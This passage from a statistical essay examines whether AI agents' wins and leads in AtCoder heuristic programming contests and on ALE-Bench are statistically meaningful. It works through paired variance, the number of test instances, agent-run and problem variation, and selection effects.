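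A newer language model may also have been trained on published solutions to an old contest. *Amplifying human performance in combinatorial competitive programming* (2024) tested an earlier system on a variant of AHC039 and could rule this out because the contest took place after the system's model was released. AgentDiscover ran on a much newer model, Claude Opus 5. Farahbakhsh and colleagues switched off web search for the AtCoder problems so that the agent couldn't look up solutions, but the model could still reproduce any that were in its training data.

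Humans can also improve their programs after a contest. In five other past contests, AgentDiscover's programs would have placed first among the original contestants. When Farahbakhsh and colleagues included submissions made after the contests, the programs placed first in two, third in two and fifth in one. CORAL's rank in AHC015 fell from fourth to 57th. Some of the late submissions may come from other AI systems, so these ranks do not show what humans can do with unlimited time.

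The ranks among the original contestants also put limits on the best human score in contests for which the paper does not list it. In AHC006, the system OpenEvolve would have placed first with 2,238,362 points, and EvoX would have placed fourth with 2,197,920, so the best human score must lie between these. AgentDiscover's 2,309,017 is therefore at least 3.2% above the best human score. With the 100 instances that AtCoder used, this lead breaks even at 16% or more, so it is very unlikely to be chance.

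The same reasoning gives a much wider range for AHC012. OpenEvolve would have placed fifth with 99,090,668 points and CORAL first with 99,977,717, so AgentDiscover's lead over the best human could be from 0.02% to 0.9%. With 50 to 300 instances, the break-even point is between 0.07% and 8%, which is too wide to support a judgement.

### AHC058

ALE-Agent entered AHC058 live on 14 December 2025 and had the same four hours as everyone else. The task was to plan 500 turns of investment in machines that produce apples and machines that build other machines. Sakana AI reports that the agent made its first submission after two hours and immediately took first place. It then competed closely with the programmer yosupo, who finished second. ALE-Agent regained the lead about two and a half hours into the contest and kept it.

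*Learning to Discover at Test Time* gives the scores as 848,373,282 for ALE-Agent and 847,674,723 for the best human. The lead is 698,559 points, or 0.082%. To be significant at the 5% level, it requires the per-instance score difference to have a standard deviation of at most 0.30% of the mean score with 50 instances, 0.51% with 150 and 0.73% with 300.

A standard deviation of half a percent is more plausible for AHC058 than for AHC039 because the top scores were closer together. The top five humans in AHC058 finished within 0.28% of each other, compared with 3.0% in AHC039, which suggests that differences on individual instances were small as well. According to Yoichi Iwata, who oversees the AHC series at AtCoder, the two leading programs both used a local search that could change a large part of the investment plan at once. Similar methods tend to reduce the spread of the paired differences.

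The paired standard deviation could therefore plausibly be 0.3%, which would make the lead significant, or 1%, which would not. Public data are not enough to determine whether ALE-Agent's program was better than yosupo's. The agent's 90 minutes in first place are not enough either, because if the instances stayed the same throughout, as they usually do in short contests, a program that happened to suit them would stay ahead at every update.

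Several AI systems have since passed the best human score on this problem.

| System | Score | Lead over the best human | Break-even for n = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance-TTT | 850,082,731 | 0.28% | 1.8% |
| SimpleTES | 849,325,750 | 0.19% | 1.2% |
| AgentDiscover | 848,724,866 | 0.12% | 0.77% |
| TTT-Discover | 848,414,228 | 0.087% | 0.55% |
| ALE-Agent | 848,373,282 | 0.082% | 0.51% |

*Evolving in Thought Space* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents Guidance-TTT, which trains a small model to suggest changes of strategy while a larger, fixed model writes the code. A standard run tries 3,840 programs. Guidance-TTT's lead is the most likely of the five to be real. TTT-Discover's advantage over ALE-Agent is only 0.005% and breaks even at 0.03%, so the order of those two systems is unresolved.

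Jiang and colleagues point out that the SimpleTES score was the highest of ten submissions, so selection inflation may account for part of its lead.

The five systems' leads over the human score are all measured from the same human total, so they are not five independent confirmations. If yosupo's program scored low by chance on those instances, all five leads are too large. Running yosupo's program and the five systems on a new set of instances would test the leads separately from that chance result.

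### The World Tour Finals

According to press reports, Przemysław Dębiak, who competes as Psyho, scored 1,812,272,558,909 points in the 2025 World Tour Finals, and OpenAI's model scored 1,654,675,725,406. Dębiak's lead is 9.5% of the model's score. AtCoder announced beforehand that it would run a system test after the ten-hour contest, using more inputs and none of the provisional ones. The rules do not give the number of inputs for either the provisional or the system test.

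The missing number hardly matters in this case. The break-even paired standard deviation is 34% with only 50 instances and 154% with 1,000. The top two programs in a field of the world's best are unlikely to differ that much from instance to instance. The lead would be in doubt only if very few instances dominated the total. With an effective number of ten, the break-even point would fall to 13%. Unless the scoring was that uneven, Dębiak's program was better than the one OpenAI's model submitted.

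No such calculation is possible for 2026, when OpenAI's system won the heuristic division. Understanding AI's account of the contest does not give the scores and calls the exact margin hard to quantify. AtCoder had extended the contest to two days, with no submissions overnight, and the organisers chose a problem meant to suit humans. Understanding AI quotes Dębiak as saying that OpenAI "completely demolished human competitors". He guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match the system's score, but stressed that this was hard to predict.

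An estimate in days cannot replace a gap in points, because contestants usually make most of their progress early and then make only small gains. Several days of extra work might be worth 10% of the score or 0.5%. Dębiak had just seen the standings and had won the previous year, and his wording suggests a large gap. OpenAI's program was probably better, but the statistical question can't be answered from the published figures until someone combines the two final totals with the number of system-test instances. AtCoder again used new inputs for the final test and counted only each entrant's last submission, so luck on the provisional instances should not have affected the result.

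### A win under agreed rules

Supporters of these results can reply that rules decide a contest, rather than a test of statistical significance as in an experiment. All entrants accepted the rules in advance, including the number of instances, and ran on the same instances, so the highest total wins however small the margin. Requiring statistical significance would also invalidate many human victories. In AHC058, yosupo finished 0.087% ahead of the next human, which is almost exactly ALE-Agent's lead over yosupo, so anyone who dismisses the agent's lead as luck would have to say the same of yosupo's.

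The reply is correct for contests that an AI system actually entered. ALE-Agent won AHC058, regardless of any standard deviation. It competed by special permission and made 4,773 calls to language models, which cost about $1,300 in total. Those are reasons to discuss the rules for future contests, but they don't undo a result that AtCoder accepted.

TTT-Discover never entered AHC039, so its 65-point lead can serve only as evidence about which program is better, and that evidence is very weak. ALE-Agent did win a contest, but even that win doesn't establish which program or agent is better in general.

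Testing on more instances makes the two questions more likely to have the same answer. If the paired standard deviation in AHC058 was 1% (an invented figure), about 1,200 instances would have given an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.082%. At two seconds per run, that takes 40 minutes of computing per finalist, and organisers would need to do it only for the top few.

### Real gaps that a small set hides

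A gap that fails the break-even check is not evidence that the two programs are equally good. With 150 instances and the invented standard deviation of 5%, the 95% confidence interval for TTT-Discover's lead runs from about −0.79% to +0.81%, so either program could be better by more than the running example's 0.5% gap. This result would not justify claiming either that the AI system has reached human level or that it has beaten the best human.

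The same mistake can make an AI system look worse than it is. CORAL finished 343 points behind the best human in AHC039, a deficit that breaks even at 0.38% with 150 instances. A gap this small is weak evidence that CORAL's program would lose on new maps. In the running example, a solver whose true mean is 0.5% higher still loses 24% of contests with 50 instances.

AHC025 is a real example of a small set that seems to have understated a gap, though the gap was between two AI systems. Lower raw scores are better in this contest. AgentDiscover's average raw score was 12.3% lower than CORAL's on 50 public instances, and its total was 26.0% lower on the 5,000 official instances.

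The formula for two sets of totals gives a paired standard deviation of about 97% of CORAL's average cost. This is a rough estimate from a single pair of programs, and both systems had used the public instances during their search, which may have distorted the smaller gap. If the estimate is right, the 12.3% gap was only 0.9 standard errors from zero, so the 50 instances alone were not enough to tell which program was better. The 26.0% gap on the official set is about 19 standard errors from zero.

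The estimate is also a reason not to use the invented 5% as a default. Costs in AHC025 evidently varied far more between programs than that, so an organiser who planned a test of average cost assuming a standard deviation of 5% would have used far too few instances.

AHC025, however, used rank-based scoring instead of average cost. Under that rule, AgentDiscover's total was only 0.27% higher than CORAL's on the same 5,000 instances. The same runs can show a 26% gap in cost and a 0.27% gap in rank points, so an analyst has to take the gap and the standard deviation from the same scoring rule.

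The contest's ranking rule also affects the comparison with humans. Farahbakhsh and colleagues report that AgentDiscover reached 1.96 times the quality of the human winner and CORAL 1.72 times, with quality measured by average cost. These figures compare the AI systems' averages on the 50 public instances with the winner's average on the 5,000 official ones. Because the comparison is unpaired, differences in difficulty between the two sets do not cancel. Those differences probably don't explain a ratio near 2, unless a few instances with very high costs raised the winner's average. But under the contest's rule, CORAL would have finished second to the human winner despite its apparently much lower average cost.

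## Repeating agent runs and adding problems

Unlimited hidden instances would show which of two submitted solvers is better on one problem, but not which AI system is better, because another agent run or another problem might give a different result. If ALE-Agent's AHC058 program beat yosupo's on a million new instances, we would know that it was the better program for that problem. Predicting the agent's place in the next contest would still require results from other runs and other problems.

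### Three sources of variation

Suppose an AI system attempts p problems, makes r agent runs on each, and submits one solver per run, which the organiser tests on n hidden instances. To average over problems, the analyst needs a common scale, such as AtCoder's *performance*, a rating-like number that depends on a contestant's rank in one contest. The variance of the system's average result is then

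V_problem / p + V_agent / (p × r) + V_seed / (p × r × n).

V_problem is the variance of the system's expected result between problems, V_agent is the variance between agent runs on the same problem, and V_seed is the variance between hidden instances, including solver randomness. More instances reduce only the V_seed term, more runs reduce the V_agent and V_seed terms, and more problems reduce all three. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) gives a two-level version for language models that answer the same questions several times.

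The formula assumes that the problems are drawn at random from the kind of problem the claim is about, and that each run is scored on new hidden instances. If all runs on a problem use the same hidden set, they share some of the error that comes from the choice of instances, and extra runs don't reduce that shared error.

In an invented example, the standard deviation is 500 rating points between problems, 250 between agent runs and 50 between draws of a whole hidden set, so V_seed/n is 50². With 40 problems and one run on each, the standard error is √((500² + 250² + 50²)/40), or 88.7 points.

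| Problems | Agent runs per problem | Seed noise | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 561 |
| 1 | 40 | 50 | 502 |
| 10 | 1 | 50 | 177 |
| 10 | 4 | 50 | 163 |
| 40 | 1 | 50 | 88.7 |
| 40 | 1 | none | 88.4 |
| 40 | 5 | 50 | 81.1 |
| 200 | 1 | 50 | 39.7 |

Removing all the seed noise lowers the standard error by only 0.3 points. Forty runs give a standard error of 502 on one problem, 163 when spread over ten problems, and 88.7 when spread over forty.

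If the claim is only about these 40 problems, V_problem drops out of the formula. One run per problem then gives a standard error of 40 points, and five runs per problem give 18.

### What repetition can buy

New problems are often hard to get. If the analyst wants human results on every problem, going from 40 problems to 200 would take 9 to 16 years at AtCoder's pace of 10 to 18 contests a year. An extra run is much easier to arrange. In 2025, ALE-Agent's language-model fees were about $100 per problem.

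In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 language models five times on each of 99 programming problems from LeetCode, a practice site that marks each program right or wrong. On average, a model got the same result all five times on about 80% of the problems, so extra runs added little information. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval for new problems by only 14%. In the invented case above, the limit is 11%.

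Zhou and colleagues also give a formula for the best number of runs per problem:

r = √((run variance / problem variance) × (cost of a problem / cost of a run)).

In the invented example, the run variance, including seed noise, is 0.26 times the problem variance. About five runs per problem is best if a new problem costs 100 times as much as an agent run, and one is enough if it costs four times as much. Estimating the two variances separately still takes two or three runs on some problems, as it does in a pilot with solvers.

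### ALE-Bench's protocol and the spread of its results

After the single private evaluation of an AI system's program, ALE-Bench calculates the rank the program would have earned among the original contestants and converts it into a performance value, usually between 0 and 3500. When Imajuku and colleagues tested AI systems that repeatedly improved their programs in 2025, they allowed at most four hours per problem, even for contests where people had two weeks.

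The full version has 40 problems, 23 from short contests and 17 from long ones. An AtCoder administrator chose ten of them for the lite version, aiming for a varied and relatively hard set. Across 73 sets of results, average performance on the two versions had a correlation of 0.92. But most systems scored lower on the lite version, so averages from the two versions are not comparable.

Newer models have superseded those tested in 2025, but the spread of the 2025 scores is still informative. OpenAI's o4-mini-high averaged 1520 across the 40 problems, with scores from 791 to 2545. The standard deviation was 410, which gives the average a standard error of 65. Because the model ran once per problem, this spread combines all three sources of variation.

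ALE-Agent averaged 1879 on the ten problems in the lite version, with a standard deviation of 521. It averaged 2285 on the five short contests and 1474 on the five long ones. Because the lite version fixes the number of each, it is better to calculate the standard error from the variance within each format, which gives about 100. Treating the ten problems as one random sample gives 165. Both figures are rough with so few problems.

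### Do long contests smooth out luck?

Imajuku and colleagues acknowledge that 40 problems are few for a benchmark. They argue that a long attempt involves many steps of trial and error, so fluctuations average out and the outcome varies little. They add that AtCoder's organisers and contestants trust ratings based on the same kind of contest.

The first argument is plausible for small, independent improvements. If one of 100 attempts to speed up a program fails, another may succeed. But the steps of a search are not independent, because an agent that commits to a poor approach early may spend the remaining hours refining it. Imajuku and colleagues ran each configuration once, so they did not measure how much results vary between runs. They say that multiple runs are essential to establish statistical validity. Even if every run gave the same result, results would still vary between problems.

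Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) provide some evidence from later repeated runs on AHC039. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, they studied how a short statement of values in a coding agent's instructions affects the programs it writes. They kept the language model and task the same, ran the agent ten times with each statement, and scored the final programs on the contest's 150 official private instances, the number assumed above.

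Instructions that favoured bold changes gave significantly better results than a control that told the agent it had no values, but the control run still won about 20 of the 100 possible pairings of one run from each group. If the scores follow a bell curve, the improvement was about 1.2 times the standard deviation between runs, and detecting it with 80% power takes about 11 runs of each version. Some larger effects were clear, since every run with the bold instructions beat every run with instructions that favoured caution. These comparisons show that a single run can reverse the order of two versions of an agent, but not how many rating points a lucky run is worth.

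The same experiments show why repeating runs on one problem is not enough. Instructions that emphasised concern for others beat the control in about 78% of pairings on a circle-packing task but lost in about 94% on the game 2048. Ten runs on either task alone would have been misleading about the instructions' general effect.

Averages over many tasks can be stable even when single results are not. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents optimize whole applications, the reward of the same agent on the same task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points between runs. Scores averaged over all tasks had standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points across three rounds, and the top two agents and the last-place agent kept their ranks. All three rounds used the same tasks, so they don't show how the ranking would change with new ones.

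### Later ALE-Bench data

The public leaderboard has since changed its protocol to reduce the effect of luck in the simplest setting, where a model writes a program without refining it. According to Sakana AI's *ALE-Bench Leaderboard* (2026), updated in March 2026, each model now produces 15 responses, and only the one with the median score on 50 local instances counts. For bell-shaped results, the median of 15 responses varies about a third as much as a single response. In the invented case, this lowers the standard deviation between runs from 250 to about 80, but the standard error over 40 problems falls only from 88.7 to about 80.

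Imajuku and colleagues also report results after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps of refinement. These show the benefit of longer attempts, but they are not repeats of the same attempt. Stanford's AIMS Lab lists data for 102 models at five such refinement budgets, but records only whether the judge accepted each program, which discards differences in quality. Epoch AI takes its ALE-Bench results from the public leaderboard, so its chart is not an independent replication.

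### Run-to-run differences on Codeforces

Ratings from ordinary programming contests can vary much more. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Elo Lies*, built a benchmark from 37 contests on Codeforces, where programs either solve a problem or fail. To measure variation between runs, they ran five models three times each on eight of these contests. They converted each result into an Elo rating, which depends on the model's rank among the human contestants.

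The model MiniMax-M2 averaged 1832 over the eight contests in its first run and 1483 in its third, a difference of 349 points. Kimi K2's averages stayed within 29 points of each other. If luck is independent between contests, these ranges imply a standard deviation between runs of roughly 550 points per contest for MiniMax-M2 and 45 for Kimi K2. Three runs give only a crude estimate, but the invented 250 lies well between these two values. Because the two models differ so much, one model's variation is a poor guide to another's.

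The largest difference in a single contest was 1,348 points. DeepSeek v3.1 solved one problem in one run of a very hard contest and none in another run. The choice of contests also mattered, since the same model scored 2070 in one difficulty division and 948 in another.

These figures probably overstate the variation in optimization contests. A Codeforces contest has a handful of problems, so solving one more can change a rank a lot, whereas a slightly worse route planner usually loses only a few places. But optimization contests have all-or-nothing outcomes too. In the ALE-Bench experiments, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes submitted programs that ran for 1.98 of the 2 seconds allowed, and a few exceeded the limit in the private test and scored zero. The model's performance was 123 on AHC012 and −70 on AHC020, compared with an average of 1352. Scoring 1352 on those two problems would have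 raised its average by about 66 points.

Detecting small improvements takes many repeated runs, even on a large pass/fail benchmark. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues for 500 software tasks, in which detecting a gain of two percentage points takes about nine runs and detecting a gain of one point takes about 36.

### Comparing two systems on the same problems

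Pairing by problem, like pairing by instance, removes the part of the effect that both systems share. AtCoder's performance scale already removes some of the problem effect, because a problem that is hard for everyone also lowers the human scores. The remaining effect is how well each problem suits the AI system compared with people. Two systems that are both good at simulated annealing will tend to do well on the same problems, so their results will be correlated.

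Suppose both systems have the invented variances above and their problem effects have a correlation of 0.8. Testing each system on its own 40 problems would give a standard error of 125 points for the difference between them. Testing both on the same 40 problems would reduce it to 76. If the correlation were zero, using the same problems would not reduce the standard error.

Pairing doesn't cancel the random variation between agent runs, so repeating runs helps more when comparing two systems than when measuring one. Five runs per problem lower the standard error of the difference by 26%, from 76 to 56, compared with 9% for a single system's average.

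In the 2025 scores, for example, o4-mini-high averaged 303 points more than GPT-4.1 mini across the 40 problems. The standard deviation of the paired differences was 387, which gives a standard error of 61. The standard error would have been 82 if the two models' results had been unrelated. The gap is about five standard errors, so o4-mini-high was clearly better on problems like these.

Many reported leads are much smaller and rest on fewer problems. *KAPSO* (2026) reports an average performance of 1909.4 for its agent against 1879.3 for ALE-Agent, and concludes that its agent generalizes more reliably. With ten problems, this lead is significant only if the standard deviation of the paired differences is below 42 points, about a ninth of that in the real example. *KAPSO* notes that the small number of contests may introduce noise, and gives the example of AHC039, where ALE-Agent scored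 2880. Without that problem, ALE-Agent's average would fall to 1768.

*The FM Agent* (2025) claims a large lead on long contests, with 1701.8 points against ALE-Agent's 1473.8. The lite version has only five long contests, so the break-even standard deviation is 184. On the full version's 17 long contests, the paired differences between o4-mini-high and GPT-4.1 mini had a higher standard deviation, 268. FM Agent may well be better, but single results on five contests are weak evidence for it.

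### One win and a whole record

ALE-Agent's results in live contests vary widely. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* reports that the agent came 154th in AHC046 and 21st in AHC047, the next contest in the series. Seven months later it came first in AHC058, by less than 0.1%. The agent made only one official attempt at each contest, and Sakana AI changed the agent's design and language models between May and December 2025. The improvement therefore combines progress, the choice of problem and luck, which three results are not enough to separate.

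The agent's overall record is less impressive than its win. After AHC058, Sakana AI calculated a virtual rating of 2592 for the agent, which placed it 66th among active users. That is still around the top 1%, since AtCoder had about 6,100 active users in May 2025. The company also says AI does not yet always rival top humans.

Quoting only the first place overstates an agent's performance because it selects the best result from a series, just as choosing the best of many submissions does. Suppose an agent's true average performance is 2000 and its results have the invented standard deviation of 561 from one contest to the next. It would reach 2880, ALE-Agent's best result on the lite version, in about 6% of contests, and would have about an even chance of doing so at least once in 12 contests.

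The rating can also overstate typical performance, because AtCoder's formula rewards exceptional results and penalizes poor ones very little. Imajuku and colleagues found that people rated between 2500 and 2600 had an average performance of only 2066 and reached 2400 in 27% of their contests. An agent rated 2592 may likewise perform well below that level in a typical contest.

One contest is a poor measure of a human expert too, because human performance also varies between contests. People rated between 2050 and 2150 averaged a performance of 1653, reaching 2000 in 22.5% of their contests and 2400 in 4%. These figures imply a standard deviation of a little over 400 points from contest to contest, after allowing for differences between these people. That is similar to o4-mini-high's 410.

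To compare an AI system with a particular person, an analyst should use every contest that both entered. If each competitor's results have a standard deviation of 410 points and are unrelated to the other's, the average difference over ten contests has a standard error of about 183 points. Ten contests would then give an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of a little over 500 points. Detecting a smaller gap as reliably would take more contests.
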